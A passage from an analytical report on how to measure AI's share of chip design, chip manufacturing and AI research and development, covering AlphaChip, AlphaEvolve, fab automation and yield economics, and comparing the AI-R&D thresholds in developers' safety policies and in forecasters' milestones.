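All three terms are quick estimates. Density measures how crowded the parts are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. The table shows the results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor at 45 nanometres.

| Method | Score (lower is better) | Final wire length (human = 1) | Total delay beyond target | Resources |
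|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 1.12 | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.02 | 0.89 | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 1 | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

The human experts had the worst score but the best timing, so for this design a method could keep improving on its assigned goal without producing a better chip. Goldie and colleagues respond that such scores are often only loosely related to the final result, and that the weights need adjusting for older processes like this one.

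Neither side's evidence settles how well AlphaChip does on Google's own chips. In May 2020, Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. But vendors' licences forbid public comparisons with their products, and Cheng and colleagues say Google had still not released all its data and code by November 2025. Both sides also have a stake in the outcome, since Google developed AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop RePlAce.

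*Nature* investigated the criticisms and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding their work. There is good evidence that Google uses the layouts, because it has little reason to accept worse chips for a research paper. The evidence that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software is much weaker. The title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that other researchers are still working on the problem.

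The dispute's effect on AI's share of the work depends on the measure. All 25 Trillium layouts count towards AI's task share if people would otherwise have made them. But if a commercial program could have produced layouts nearly as good within an hour, removing AlphaChip would have made very little difference to Google.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, also from Google, searches for better programs instead of better positions. An engineer provides instructions, starting code and a program that scores the results, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Language models propose changes to the code. The system tests each version and keeps the highest-scoring ones that work, which the models then change further.

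Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimized circuit for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The system proposed a change to the circuit's Verilog code, and engineers included it in an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind did not say how much area or power this saved.

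AlphaEvolve's published savings come from software. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. If that computing power tripled every year, 0.7% would equal a little over two days of growth. AlphaEvolve also made a key calculation in training Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster, and reduced the engineering work from weeks to days. The speedup cut training time by 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of training time, and making it instantaneous could not have saved more than that.

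By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. This is stronger evidence of AI taking over design work than the single circuit, but Google DeepMind again did not say how much the finished chip improved or what fraction of the design went through AlphaEvolve.

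### Agents that design whole processors

Design Conductor, Verkor's agent, performs all the steps itself. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word description of a simple processor, a simulator that showed the correct result of every instruction, and some manuals and programming tools. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the logic code, tested each part and ran conventional layout software. When the processor's results differed from the simulator's, the agent traced the fault. In one case, the processor had carried out instructions that it should have discarded after a jump. The agent then revised the code to make the circuit faster. After 12 hours it had several complete layouts.

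Nobody steered the agent during the run, so it came close to completing an entire design unassisted. The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz against a target of 1.6 and performs about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The agent used an academic process kit, and the chip was not manufactured. Verkor reported the result itself, though it promised to release the code so that others could check it.

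The simulator may have made the hardest step easier, since an engineer testing a new kind of AI chip often has to work out the correct behaviour before looking for departures from it. Verkor has since reported that its agent built a more relevant design, an accelerator for running AI models, in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026) cites the paper reporting this result.

University-style projects describe more clearly what people still do. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, coding and testing, and measured each version on a programmable chip. This division of work matches "leads" on Epoch AI's scale. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), engineers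 guided an agent through the design of two simple processors, especially in debugging, which is closer to "collaborates".

In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), a lead agent holds the specification and assigns work to other agents, including one that reads papers for ideas to test, one that draws the circuit and one that approves the result. The filter is a small analog circuit, and all of these designs are far simpler than a TPU. These designs show that agents can now do each step in some form, but not how much agents contribute to the chips that AI companies buy.

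### Tools and workers

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, separates conventional solvers with learned parts from agents that run the design process. AlphaChip belongs to the first group. Engineers give it the components, the available space and the scoring method, and it only chooses where the components go. Design Conductor belongs to the second group because it decides what to do next and which tool to use. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. It can write code that nobody anticipated, but an engineer still chooses the problem and defines success.

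Counting only the second group as labour would exclude real work. If an engineer used to spend eight weeks on a layout and AlphaChip now does it, those eight weeks of work have moved from a person to AI, even though AlphaChip is a narrow system. It is therefore better to classify tasks than systems. A task that an optimizer takes over should count as AI labour, while choosing the goal and judging the result still count as human work.

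The distinction between tools and workers is more useful for predicting how far AI's share of chip design can rise. Even if AlphaChip placed every macro on every chip, it would do none of the verification. As an agent improves, it can take on other tasks and the decisions that connect them.

Engineers had already optimized the multiplication circuit and might never have returned to it. If so, AlphaEvolve's change improved the chip without replacing anyone's work. The versions AlphaEvolve tried and rejected shouldn't count as labour either, because no company would have paid people to try them.

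### Why layout software belongs to the baseline

One of the designs in Cheng and colleagues' tests has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million logic gates. People can arrange the macros in under 12 hours. Placing the gates by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one person about three and a half years of full-time work, not counting the wiring. Compared with layout done entirely by hand, conventional software does nearly all of the work.

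Like compilers, this software doesn't count toward AI's share because of the reference date. By 2019, just before AlphaChip, no engineer's job included placing millions of gates. A list of engineers' tasks from that year would therefore omit gate placement but include arranging macros, writing logic code and debugging.

A fixed date also avoids arguments about which algorithms count as AI. Simulated annealing dates from 1983 and can do the same job as AlphaChip, sometimes with better scores. If only programs that learn counted as AI, a company could raise its AI share by switching from annealing, which only searches, to AlphaChip, even if its engineers' work and its chips stayed the same. With a 2019 baseline, tasks that the company had already automated with annealing by then don't count, whichever program does them now.

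Two companies could still get different results from the same baseline date. One that arranged macros by hand in 2019 would report a gain from AlphaChip, while one that already used a commercial program would report almost none. An industry-wide figure should therefore be based on what companies actually did, with a separate figure for how much better AI is than the best conventional software.

### What outsiders can observe

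People outside a chip company can see parts of all four measures, but none of them completely.

| Measure | Visible from outside | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task share | The number of AlphaChip layouts in some chips; how many teams use AI | The total number of blocks; the hours each task used to take |
| Unaided completion | Published designs, which others can test | Results for commercial chips, including failed attempts |
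| Engineering hours saved | Companies' statements, such as "weeks to days" | Time records from before and after |
| Improvement in the finished chip | Speed and power use, once customers have the chip | The same chip designed without AI |

Whether AI completed a task without human help is the easiest claim to check, provided the developer publishes the specification, the code and a record of human involvement. Claims about hours saved are the hardest to check because they depend on private records. Verification's share of project time hardly changed between 2018 and 2026, but AI may still have saved time. The share would stay the same if AI sped up verification and the other steps equally, or if designs became harder to test as fast as the tools improved.

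First-attempt success rates also don't isolate AI's contribution. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on non-programmable chips had a design that was ready for production on the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Foster warns that the survey doesn't establish a cause, but he points to the greater complexity of chips that combine more processors, software and security requirements. AI may have prevented many bugs while these more complex designs introduced even more.

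Customers can measure a finished chip precisely, but they can't tell which improvements came from AI. Even the published reduction in wire length is weak evidence of AI's contribution. In the table for the four-core processor, Cadence's program used 30% less wire than AlphaChip, but the design's total power was only 3% lower. At that ratio, the 6.2% reduction in Trillium's wire length would lower the power of those blocks by about 0.6%. Wires may affect power more in modern processes, so the reduction could be larger.

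Google could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of blocks in each TPU and repeating its blind study on a random sample of them. Engineers would choose between layouts by AlphaChip, people and the best conventional software without knowing the source of each. The software vendors would have to permit publication of the results. Even without the study, the block counts would make it possible to express "25 layouts" as a share of all blocks.

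## Chip manufacturing: what AI could take over and how to count it

A factory needs months to turn a finished layout into working chips. A modern fab has few people on its floor and many machines, most of which ran without human operators well before today's AI. Working out what AI has added therefore takes more care in chip manufacturing than in software.

### The work in and around a fab

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines add a layer of material, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted parts, and clean and measure the result. A leading-edge wafer goes through hundreds of such steps. In packaging, other machines cut up the wafer and connect the working chips to memory and to a base that fits a circuit board.

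| Work | Physical part | Cognitive part |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer transport | Carrying sealed boxes of wafers between machines | Choosing routes |
| Process steps | Coating, printing, etching, cleaning | Setting the recipe, such as temperatures and times |
| Inspection | Scanning and measuring wafers | Deciding which marks are real defects |
| Scheduling | None | Choosing which wafers each machine takes next |
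| Maintenance | Cleaning machines and replacing worn parts | Diagnosing faults and predicting failures |
| Process engineering and yield | Running test wafers | Tracing bad chips to a cause and changing the recipe |
| Making equipment | Assembling and aligning lithography and other machines | Designing them |
| Building fabs | Construction and installing machines | Planning and checking |
| Packaging | Cutting, stacking and joining chips | Recipes, inspection and fault-finding, as in the fab |

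Much of the work people still do in chip manufacturing is cognitive. At the end of 2025, TSMC had 90,557 employees, of whom 24,917 were technicians and 44,690 were "professionals", a category that presumably includes most of its engineers. Over the previous year, the number of professionals grew by 10% and the number of technicians by 2%. Some professionals do research rather than run factories, but AI could take over a good part of the work professionals do without robots.

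### Automation that came before today's AI

In large fabs, overhead vehicles carry the wafers, and software decides where to send them. Suppose that in 2019 a fab moved all its wafers this way, using software that followed fixed rules, and has since replaced the rules with a model that learns from data. The share of moves directed by AI has gone from zero to 100%, but the automated share was already 100%, so AI has taken over no work from people. If the model gets 3% more wafers through the same machines, AI's contribution is that 3% increase.

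The automated share of the work can also rise without any change in AI's share. For example, TSMC has developed a new wafer carrier so that its automated transport vehicles can serve advanced packaging, where they could replace people pushing carts.

Hutcheson (2025) writes in *AI in the Semiconductor Industry* that chipmakers have used AI for decades in lithography, scheduling, fault diagnosis and improving yield, the fraction of chips that work. By the late 1980s, he says, some fabs had programs that made decisions and acted on them with minimal human intervention, which people would now call "agentic AI". Many chipmakers could therefore have told a survey thirty years ago that they used AI. As in chip design, the useful comparison is with the tasks people still did at a fixed date, such as 2019.

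### Inspection, process control and scheduling

TSMC uses machine learning, neural networks and computer vision to inspect for defects, control processes, analyse yield and detect failing machines, according to its annual report for 2025. It also uses virtual metrology, in which a model predicts a measurement, such as the thickness of a layer, from a machine's sensor readings. If a fab used to measure one wafer in 25 and a model now estimates the other 24, AI does 96% of the measurements, counting estimates as measurements. Nobody measured those 24 wafers before, so the model has replaced no labour, but it may help the fab catch a drifting machine sooner.

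TSMC doesn't say how much any of these uses improved its output. AI also may not do much of the diagnosis. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes existing machine-learning methods as mostly limited to single process steps or short sequences. A fault that appears at step 400 may have started at step 120, and tracing it back requires the wafer's whole history, so a fab could have a model at every step and still depend on engineers to connect the results.

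TSMC has built AI into the scheduling software that assigns wafers to machines, letting it consider more of the factory at once and calculate faster. SEMI describes agents, still in training, that learn routes by trial and error, balancing yield against machine use and the limits on how long a wafer may wait between steps.

Software has long done the work of computational lithography. Light blurs the patterns it prints, so the software calculates how to distort the pattern on the mask (the stencil the light passes through) to get the right shape on the wafer. As with the placement of logic gates, an AI that does this faster saves computer time rather than human work, though it may also find masks that print better. TSMC says its 2025 lithography research made better use of its most advanced scanners and reduced alignment errors between layers, but it doesn't credit AI for either.

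One of the few published numbers concerns process design kits, the files chip designers use to see what a fab's process can make. Samsung's memory business cut the time needed to readjust these kits after a process change by more than 95%, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed in TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*. That saving applies to a single task, so if readjusting the kits took 2 of every 100 hours a team worked, AI has freed less than 2% of the team's time.

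TrendForce reports that SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, is trying out AI agents on packaging and testing lines in Cheongju and expects to finish the trials by the end of the year. The company ties some employees' performance targets to deploying AI successfully, and their evaluations also reflect yield gains from AI, so SK hynix must have some internal estimate of how much AI adds to yield. The people who help produce that estimate may benefit from a high one, so outsiders should want to see how the company calculates it.

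Samsung reportedly requires suppliers to include AI agents in newly ordered machines. As it buys more of these machines, the share with an agent could rise steadily even if engineers don't let the agents decide anything.

### Robots in maintenance

Maintenance is harder to automate because someone has to open the machines. Samsung set up a team for fab robots on 1 September 2026. Its first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, which "still depends heavily on engineers" (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that the team is still mapping routes and work areas. Parts and procedures differ between machines, so Samsung has to standardize the work before robots can do it.

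Equipment makers are working on the same problem. In 2024, Lam Research launched Dextro, a robot that installs, fastens and cleans replaceable parts. Tokyo Electron is using Nvidia's software for building agents and robots, according to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026).

The best figures come from GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker that specializes in less advanced chips than those used to train AI. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two four-legged Spot robots in Singapore completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November, with a mission success rate of 99%. Each robot therefore did roughly 200 inspections a day. If a technician needed two minutes per inspection, one robot would do a little under seven hours of human work a day.

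The 99% doesn't show how many failing pumps the robots noticed or missed. The robots also work beneath the production floor and collect data, while people still make the repairs. GlobalFoundries plans to test the humanoid robot Atlas from early 2027, but the companies haven't yet identified which tasks it could do.

### Labour's share of the cost of a wafer

Replacing the people in a fab would save little money if the best-known estimate is right. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts labour at less than 2% of the cost of a wafer and equipment at well over two-thirds. The figures come from the analyst firm's own cost model, which covers individual machines and process steps.

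In the same model, a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan, though US wages are about three times as high. This is consistent with labour making up 2% of the cost in Taiwan, since tripling wages would then add 4%. If labour made up 15%, tripling wages would add 30%. The comparison covers only part of the work, because the Arizona wafers go back to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging (Tom's Hardware, *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*).

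The figure is much higher in TSMC's audited accounts. In 2025, staff costs made up NT$235.6 billion of the company's NT$1,527.8 billion cost of revenue, or 15.4%, up from 12.9% the year before. Depreciation, mostly the gradual writing-off of machines and buildings, made up 41.8%.

The accounts and the model measure different things. The cost of revenue includes packaging and mask-making as well as wafer processing, and engineers and managers across all of manufacturing. It also includes profit-sharing bonuses, so labour's share can rise just because the company had a good year. Such bonuses made up 26% of TSMC's total staff costs in 2025. The 2% is plausible for the people directly involved in processing wafers, but the 15.4% is a better guide to what TSMC would save if AI and robots replaced everyone in manufacturing.

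Neither figure includes the people who made the machines. If equipment accounts for 70% of a wafer's cost, and 40% (a made-up figure) of the price of equipment eventually goes to wages, then another 28% of the wafer's cost is labour at companies like ASML and their suppliers. Automating that work could lower costs far more than automating every job in the fab.

### What a higher yield is worth

Yield can matter more than wages. If a fab's yield rises from 80% to 90%, the same wafers give 12.5% more good chips (90 ÷ 80), and the cost of each good chip falls by 11.1%. The table compares this saving with the saving if labour cost nothing.

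| Change | Cost per good chip | Good chips from the same fab |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, if labour is 2% of cost | Falls 2% | No change |
| Free labour, if labour is 15.4% of cost | Falls 15.4% | No change |
| Yield rises from 80% to 90% | Falls 11.1% | Rises 12.5% |

With the higher labour figure, free labour would save more money than the better yield. But it would produce no extra chips unless the company spent the savings on new capacity, which takes years to build. When AI developers are waiting for chips, the last column matters more. AI could increase the supply of computing power by an eighth by doing a small part of the engineering, yet the supply could stay the same even if AI did all the work in a fab.

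The value of fewer defects also depends on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose AI helps engineers cut D from 0.1 to 0.05. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, yield rises from 90% to 95%, or 5% more good chips. For an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, it rises from 45% to 67%, or 49% more. The difference is smaller in practice because designers add spare circuits and defects tend to cluster, but the large chips used for AI still have the most to gain from better process control.

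By the same formula, raising yield from 80% to 90% requires removing more than half of the defects. Engineers often achieve this without AI as they gain experience with a process, so a rising yield alone doesn't show that AI helped.

Chipmakers could measure an AI system's effect on yield by randomly assigning wafers to go through a step with or without the system setting the recipe. AI developers would find a comparable experiment harder to run. Suppose yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 wafers in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the fab could detect an improvement of 2 points. Those 200 wafers would be a tiny fraction of a large chipmaker's output, since TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million wafers in 2025 (TSMC, 2026).

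### Four candidate thresholds

A threshold for manufacturing could use labour, engineering speed, construction speed or independence from people.

| Candidate | Work it mainly measures | Can outsiders calculate it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per wafer | Routine work in the fab | Roughly | Falls whenever factories are fuller |
| Time for a new process to reach full yield | Process engineering | No | Few results, and each process is different |
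| Time to build a fab | Construction and installation | Roughly, from announced dates | Also depends on permits, demand and subsidies |
| Output with the engineers absent | The work that still needs them | No | Expensive to test |

**Staff hours per wafer.** If everyone at TSMC works 2,000 hours a year, the company used about 13.0 hours per wafer in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, a fall of 7%. Technician hours per wafer fell by 12%. AI may not have caused either fall, because shipments grew by 16% as demand rose, and a fuller factory needs fewer people per wafer. The count also includes researchers and office staff, and it treats a simple wafer the same as an advanced one that needs far more steps. Measuring hours per working chip instead would at least account for improvements in yield.

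**Time to full yield** is the number of months from the start of production until a process reaches, for example, 90% of its eventual yield. Suppose yield normally climbs steadily from 40% to 80% over a year, and AI-assisted engineers get there in six months. Average yield in the first year rises from 60% to 70%, which gives 17% more good chips that year but no extra chips in later years. This is probably the best early threshold because it reflects cognitive work that current AI could plausibly speed up. But there are few chances to measure it. TSMC started high-volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and plans to do the same for A14, its next full generation, in 2028.

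Robots would have to do much of the work of building a fab, so a large drop in the time to build one would be a sign that the chip-production loop was starting. But the finish date can be unclear. TSMC's auditors at Deloitte & Touche treated the date on which new equipment counts as ready for use as a key audit matter, because it depends on subjective judgements by the company.

**Output without engineers.** A fab that can run almost independently of engineers for a day may not be able to do so for a month. Suppose each machine runs for an average of 50 days before it needs an engineer, and breakdowns happen at random. Without repairs, 98% of the machines would be running after one day, 55% after 30 days and 17% after 90. Output could fall faster than the number of working machines, because a wafer needs every type of machine. A threshold for output without engineers therefore has to state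 a period, such as 90% of normal output for three months.

It also has to state who is absent. A "lights out" factory has nobody on the production floor but could still have hundreds of engineers making decisions from an office, and a factory where AI makes every decision could still have technicians carrying out its instructions. SK hynix aims to have autonomous fabs by 2030, and Samsung aims to turn its plants into AI-powered autonomous factories by the same year. Nobody could tell whether either company had succeeded without a stated period and a list of the people who may remain.

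A chipmaker could measure its progress towards independence from human staff by counting how often people step in per thousand wafers. This would not put production at risk, whereas the test would require sending engineers home for three months, which no chipmaker would do.

### Public figures and trade secrets

TSMC publishes its shipments, its staff by type of job and its costs by category. It also publishes revenue by process, which shows that sales of 3-nanometre wafers grew by 73% in 2025. Prices, demand and new capacity all affect that figure, so it is a poor guide to yield. TSMC gives no figures for yield, saying only that its 2-nanometre process and first Arizona fab both have "good yield" and that its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, has "very good yield".

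The details that would show AI's contribution, such as recipes, defect counts and machine downtime, are among the industry's most valuable secrets. TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and its annual report identifies its raw-material suppliers only by letter. Outsiders can use estimates, such as TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025), which covers wafer costs at 21 manufacturers, but a cost model can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

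Secrecy probably also slows AI's progress in chip manufacturing. SEMI notes that general-purpose coding agents lack the specialized knowledge needed in a fab, and that open-source machine-learning packages contain none of the factory's context. The companies that hold the data are therefore likely to make the most progress, and they have the least reason to publish their results.

A chipmaker could publish how its time to reach full yield has changed without revealing what share of its chips work. For example, it could set the time for its 2019 process at 100 and report the time for each later process as a percentage of that. Rivals would still learn how much faster the company had become. Governments may be able to ask for more, since the United States, Germany, Japan and China have all subsidized TSMC's factories under agreements that include construction timelines.

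### Delays before an effect is visible

Even a large contribution from AI to making equipment would take years to increase the supply of chips. Suppose AI lets a lithography company start building 20% more machines in January 2027. If each machine takes 12 months to build and another 6 to ship, install and approve, and the first wafers take 4 months to process and package, the first additional chips appear around November 2028.

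The effect would also start small, because new machines join a large existing stock. If fabs own 100 of these machines and normally add 15 a year, a 20% rise in the equipment maker's output lets them add 18. After one year they have 118 instead of 115, or 2.6% more. After three years they have 154 instead of 145, or 6% more. An analyst who counted only chips might conclude that AI had done almost nothing, despite the 20% rise in equipment output.

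New factories take even longer. TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in 2025, and its second won't reach high-volume production until the second half of 2027, even on an accelerated schedule.

Better use of existing machines avoids most of this delay. Davidson and colleagues note that improving the manufacturing process could let the same number of fabs produce more chips, and an SK hynix executive has argued that new fabs alone can't meet the demand for memory. A change to a recipe or a schedule can affect finished chips within months. If AI begins to raise the supply of chips, the first sign will probably be higher output from existing fabs.

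## Thresholds that have been written down, compared

AI developers have written thresholds for AI R&D into their safety policies, and forecasters have defined milestones to compare predictions. Some of these describe a job that AI could take over and others describe a rate of progress, so a company could be past one and still far from another.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy as of November 2026, a model meets the threshold if it either produces two years of baseline progress in one year or could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

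The 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the first route more narrowly, comparing growth in effective training compute with the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at roughly 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year meant an increase of about 1,000-fold. In principle, a developer could have achieved part of that increase by buying chips. The current version has the same weakness, because it counts overall progress whatever the cause. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had met the threshold without establishing how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

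The 2025 edition also had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about almost exactly this capability.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", relative to what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

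OpenAI requires stronger security controls at the High threshold, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Even the most numerical part of this threshold is open to interpretation, because it depends on which dates are used to measure a generation. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. Four weeks is about a fifth of the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later, and a fifth of 14 weeks is less than three weeks.

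In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite in progress. The announcement contained no new wording for self-improvement, and OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

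GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates as High for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, falls short of that level. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists five tests that OpenAI used. In these, the model:

- finds out why a research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writes a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip
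- cuts the time needed to train a small language model
- improves an already-trained model within a fixed budget
- competes against reference solutions on machine-learning problems

These tests measure what a model can do alone on problems with clear scores, but the High level describes an effect on every researcher in the company. Mowshowitz considers the tests good enough when combined with experience using the model internally. In OpenAI's poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The poll comes much closer to the definition of High than the tests do, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had asked more people and named the model it was about to release.

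The Critical threshold appears to be much further away, at least if a research scientist's main job is to have ideas. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

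### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a comparable total cost.

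The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of "substantially", and it also covered models that *could* cause such an acceleration. Without the example, the company has more freedom to decide what counts as substantial. It also has to wait until the acceleration has happened, because models that could cause it are no longer covered.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

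OpenAI set itself the goal of developing an AI research intern, and nothing in its safety policy depends on that goal. In late 2025, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. It used the term to mean AI that works under people's direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

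The definition has no minimum success rate, so a system that completed only one in ten of these longer tasks might qualify. The longest tasks for which OpenAI published success rates with the claim take four to eight hours, so the rates provide no direct evidence about tasks that take days. Frequent human help doesn't count against the claim, because an intern works under direction. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which also fits the definition.

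The claim is plausible, but the target would have been easy for OpenAI to meet. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. That comparison is more demanding than the official definition, though it leaves out that companies also take interns to train and recruit future researchers.

### The forecasters' milestones

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds covers the whole economy. His central estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. "Readily" means that a business could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganization.

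These milestones are of little use for tracking AI R&D, which is a tiny part of the economy. If the world's cognitive work were worth $30 trillion a year and AI R&D staff earned $60 billion (both made-up figures), AI could take over all of AI R&D and raise Davidson's percentage by only 0.2 points. His milestones also concern what AI could do, so records of how companies use AI can't show whether it has reached them.

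The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines milestones for AI R&D. One milestone, the automated coder, is an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. A project with these AIs and no human coders would progress as fast as one with human coders and no AI. People could still choose all the experiments.

The group's other main measure, the AI R&D progress multiplier, compares algorithmic progress with and without AI over the same period. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* associates a superhuman coder with a multiplier of about 5.

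The progress multiplier differs from Anthropic's acceleration, which compares the present with the past. In the earlier example, a company's models used to gain 10 points a year, now gain 19, and would gain 11.8 without AI. Its acceleration is 1.9, but its models are improving only 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI. If growth in training compute supplies 5 points a year in every case, progress in algorithms is 14 points with AI and 6.8 without it, so the progress multiplier is 2.1. A forecaster who predicted one of these numbers but was scored on another could easily be marked wrong when they were right, or right when they were wrong.

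### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Link of the chain | Concept | Number | Baseline | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress overall | Acceleration | 2 times | An earlier rate (2018–2024 in the 2025 edition) | Observed or expected progress | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, replacement | AI R&D | Role replaced | All research scientists and engineers | Cost of the staff | A judgement of what the model can do | Anthropic |
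| OpenAI, High | AI R&D | Uplift | One mid-career assistant per researcher | 2024 | No fixed test | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | AI R&D | Role replaced | A superhuman research scientist | None | No fixed test | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | AI R&D | Acceleration | 5 times | 2024 | Several months of faster model generations | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress overall | Acceleration | "Substantial" | Historical rates | An acceleration that has already happened | Google DeepMind |
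| Google DeepMind, automation | AI R&D | Role replaced | Any one team improving AI | Cost of the team | A judgement of what the model can do | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI, research intern | AI R&D | Tasks | Tasks of up to a few days | None | OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI |
| Davidson | Cognitive work everywhere | Tasks, by value | 20% and 100% | 2022 | Ability to do the tasks profitably | Forecasters |
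| AI Futures, automated coder | Coding for AI R&D | Role replaced | All coders | Human coders without AI | A comparison of two hypothetical projects | Forecasters |
| AI Futures, progress multiplier | Algorithmic research | AI-attributable acceleration | No single cut-off | The same period without AI | An estimate of progress without AI | Forecasters |

None of these thresholds is specific to chip design or manufacturing. Davidson's cognitive tasks include the work of chip engineers, but they also include so much other work that an automated fab would barely change the total. Anthropic's acceleration threshold can reflect better hardware indirectly. If AI helped to produce twice as many chips, developers could train larger models and progress might speed up. This would happen only after the chips were in use, which might be a year or more after AI began to speed up their production. SK hynix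 and Samsung want autonomous fabs by 2030, but these are business goals, and reaching them wouldn't oblige either company to take new precautions.

The thresholds also correspond to very different amounts of help from AI. Greenblatt's formula allows a rough comparison, if computing power follows its old trend and all progress comes from research. Giving each researcher an equally productive assistant doubles the labour, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast. This speed-up is an upper limit for OpenAI's High level, if an assistant adds no more than another researcher would. Doubling the rate of progress requires 3.5 times the labour, and the fivefold speed in OpenAI's lagging indicator requires about 19 times.

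If labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other, that last number may not exist. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research on a fixed stock of chips can at most double in speed. OpenAI could then automate all of its research without ever meeting its lagging indicator, so it also needs the leading indicator.

### Two test cases

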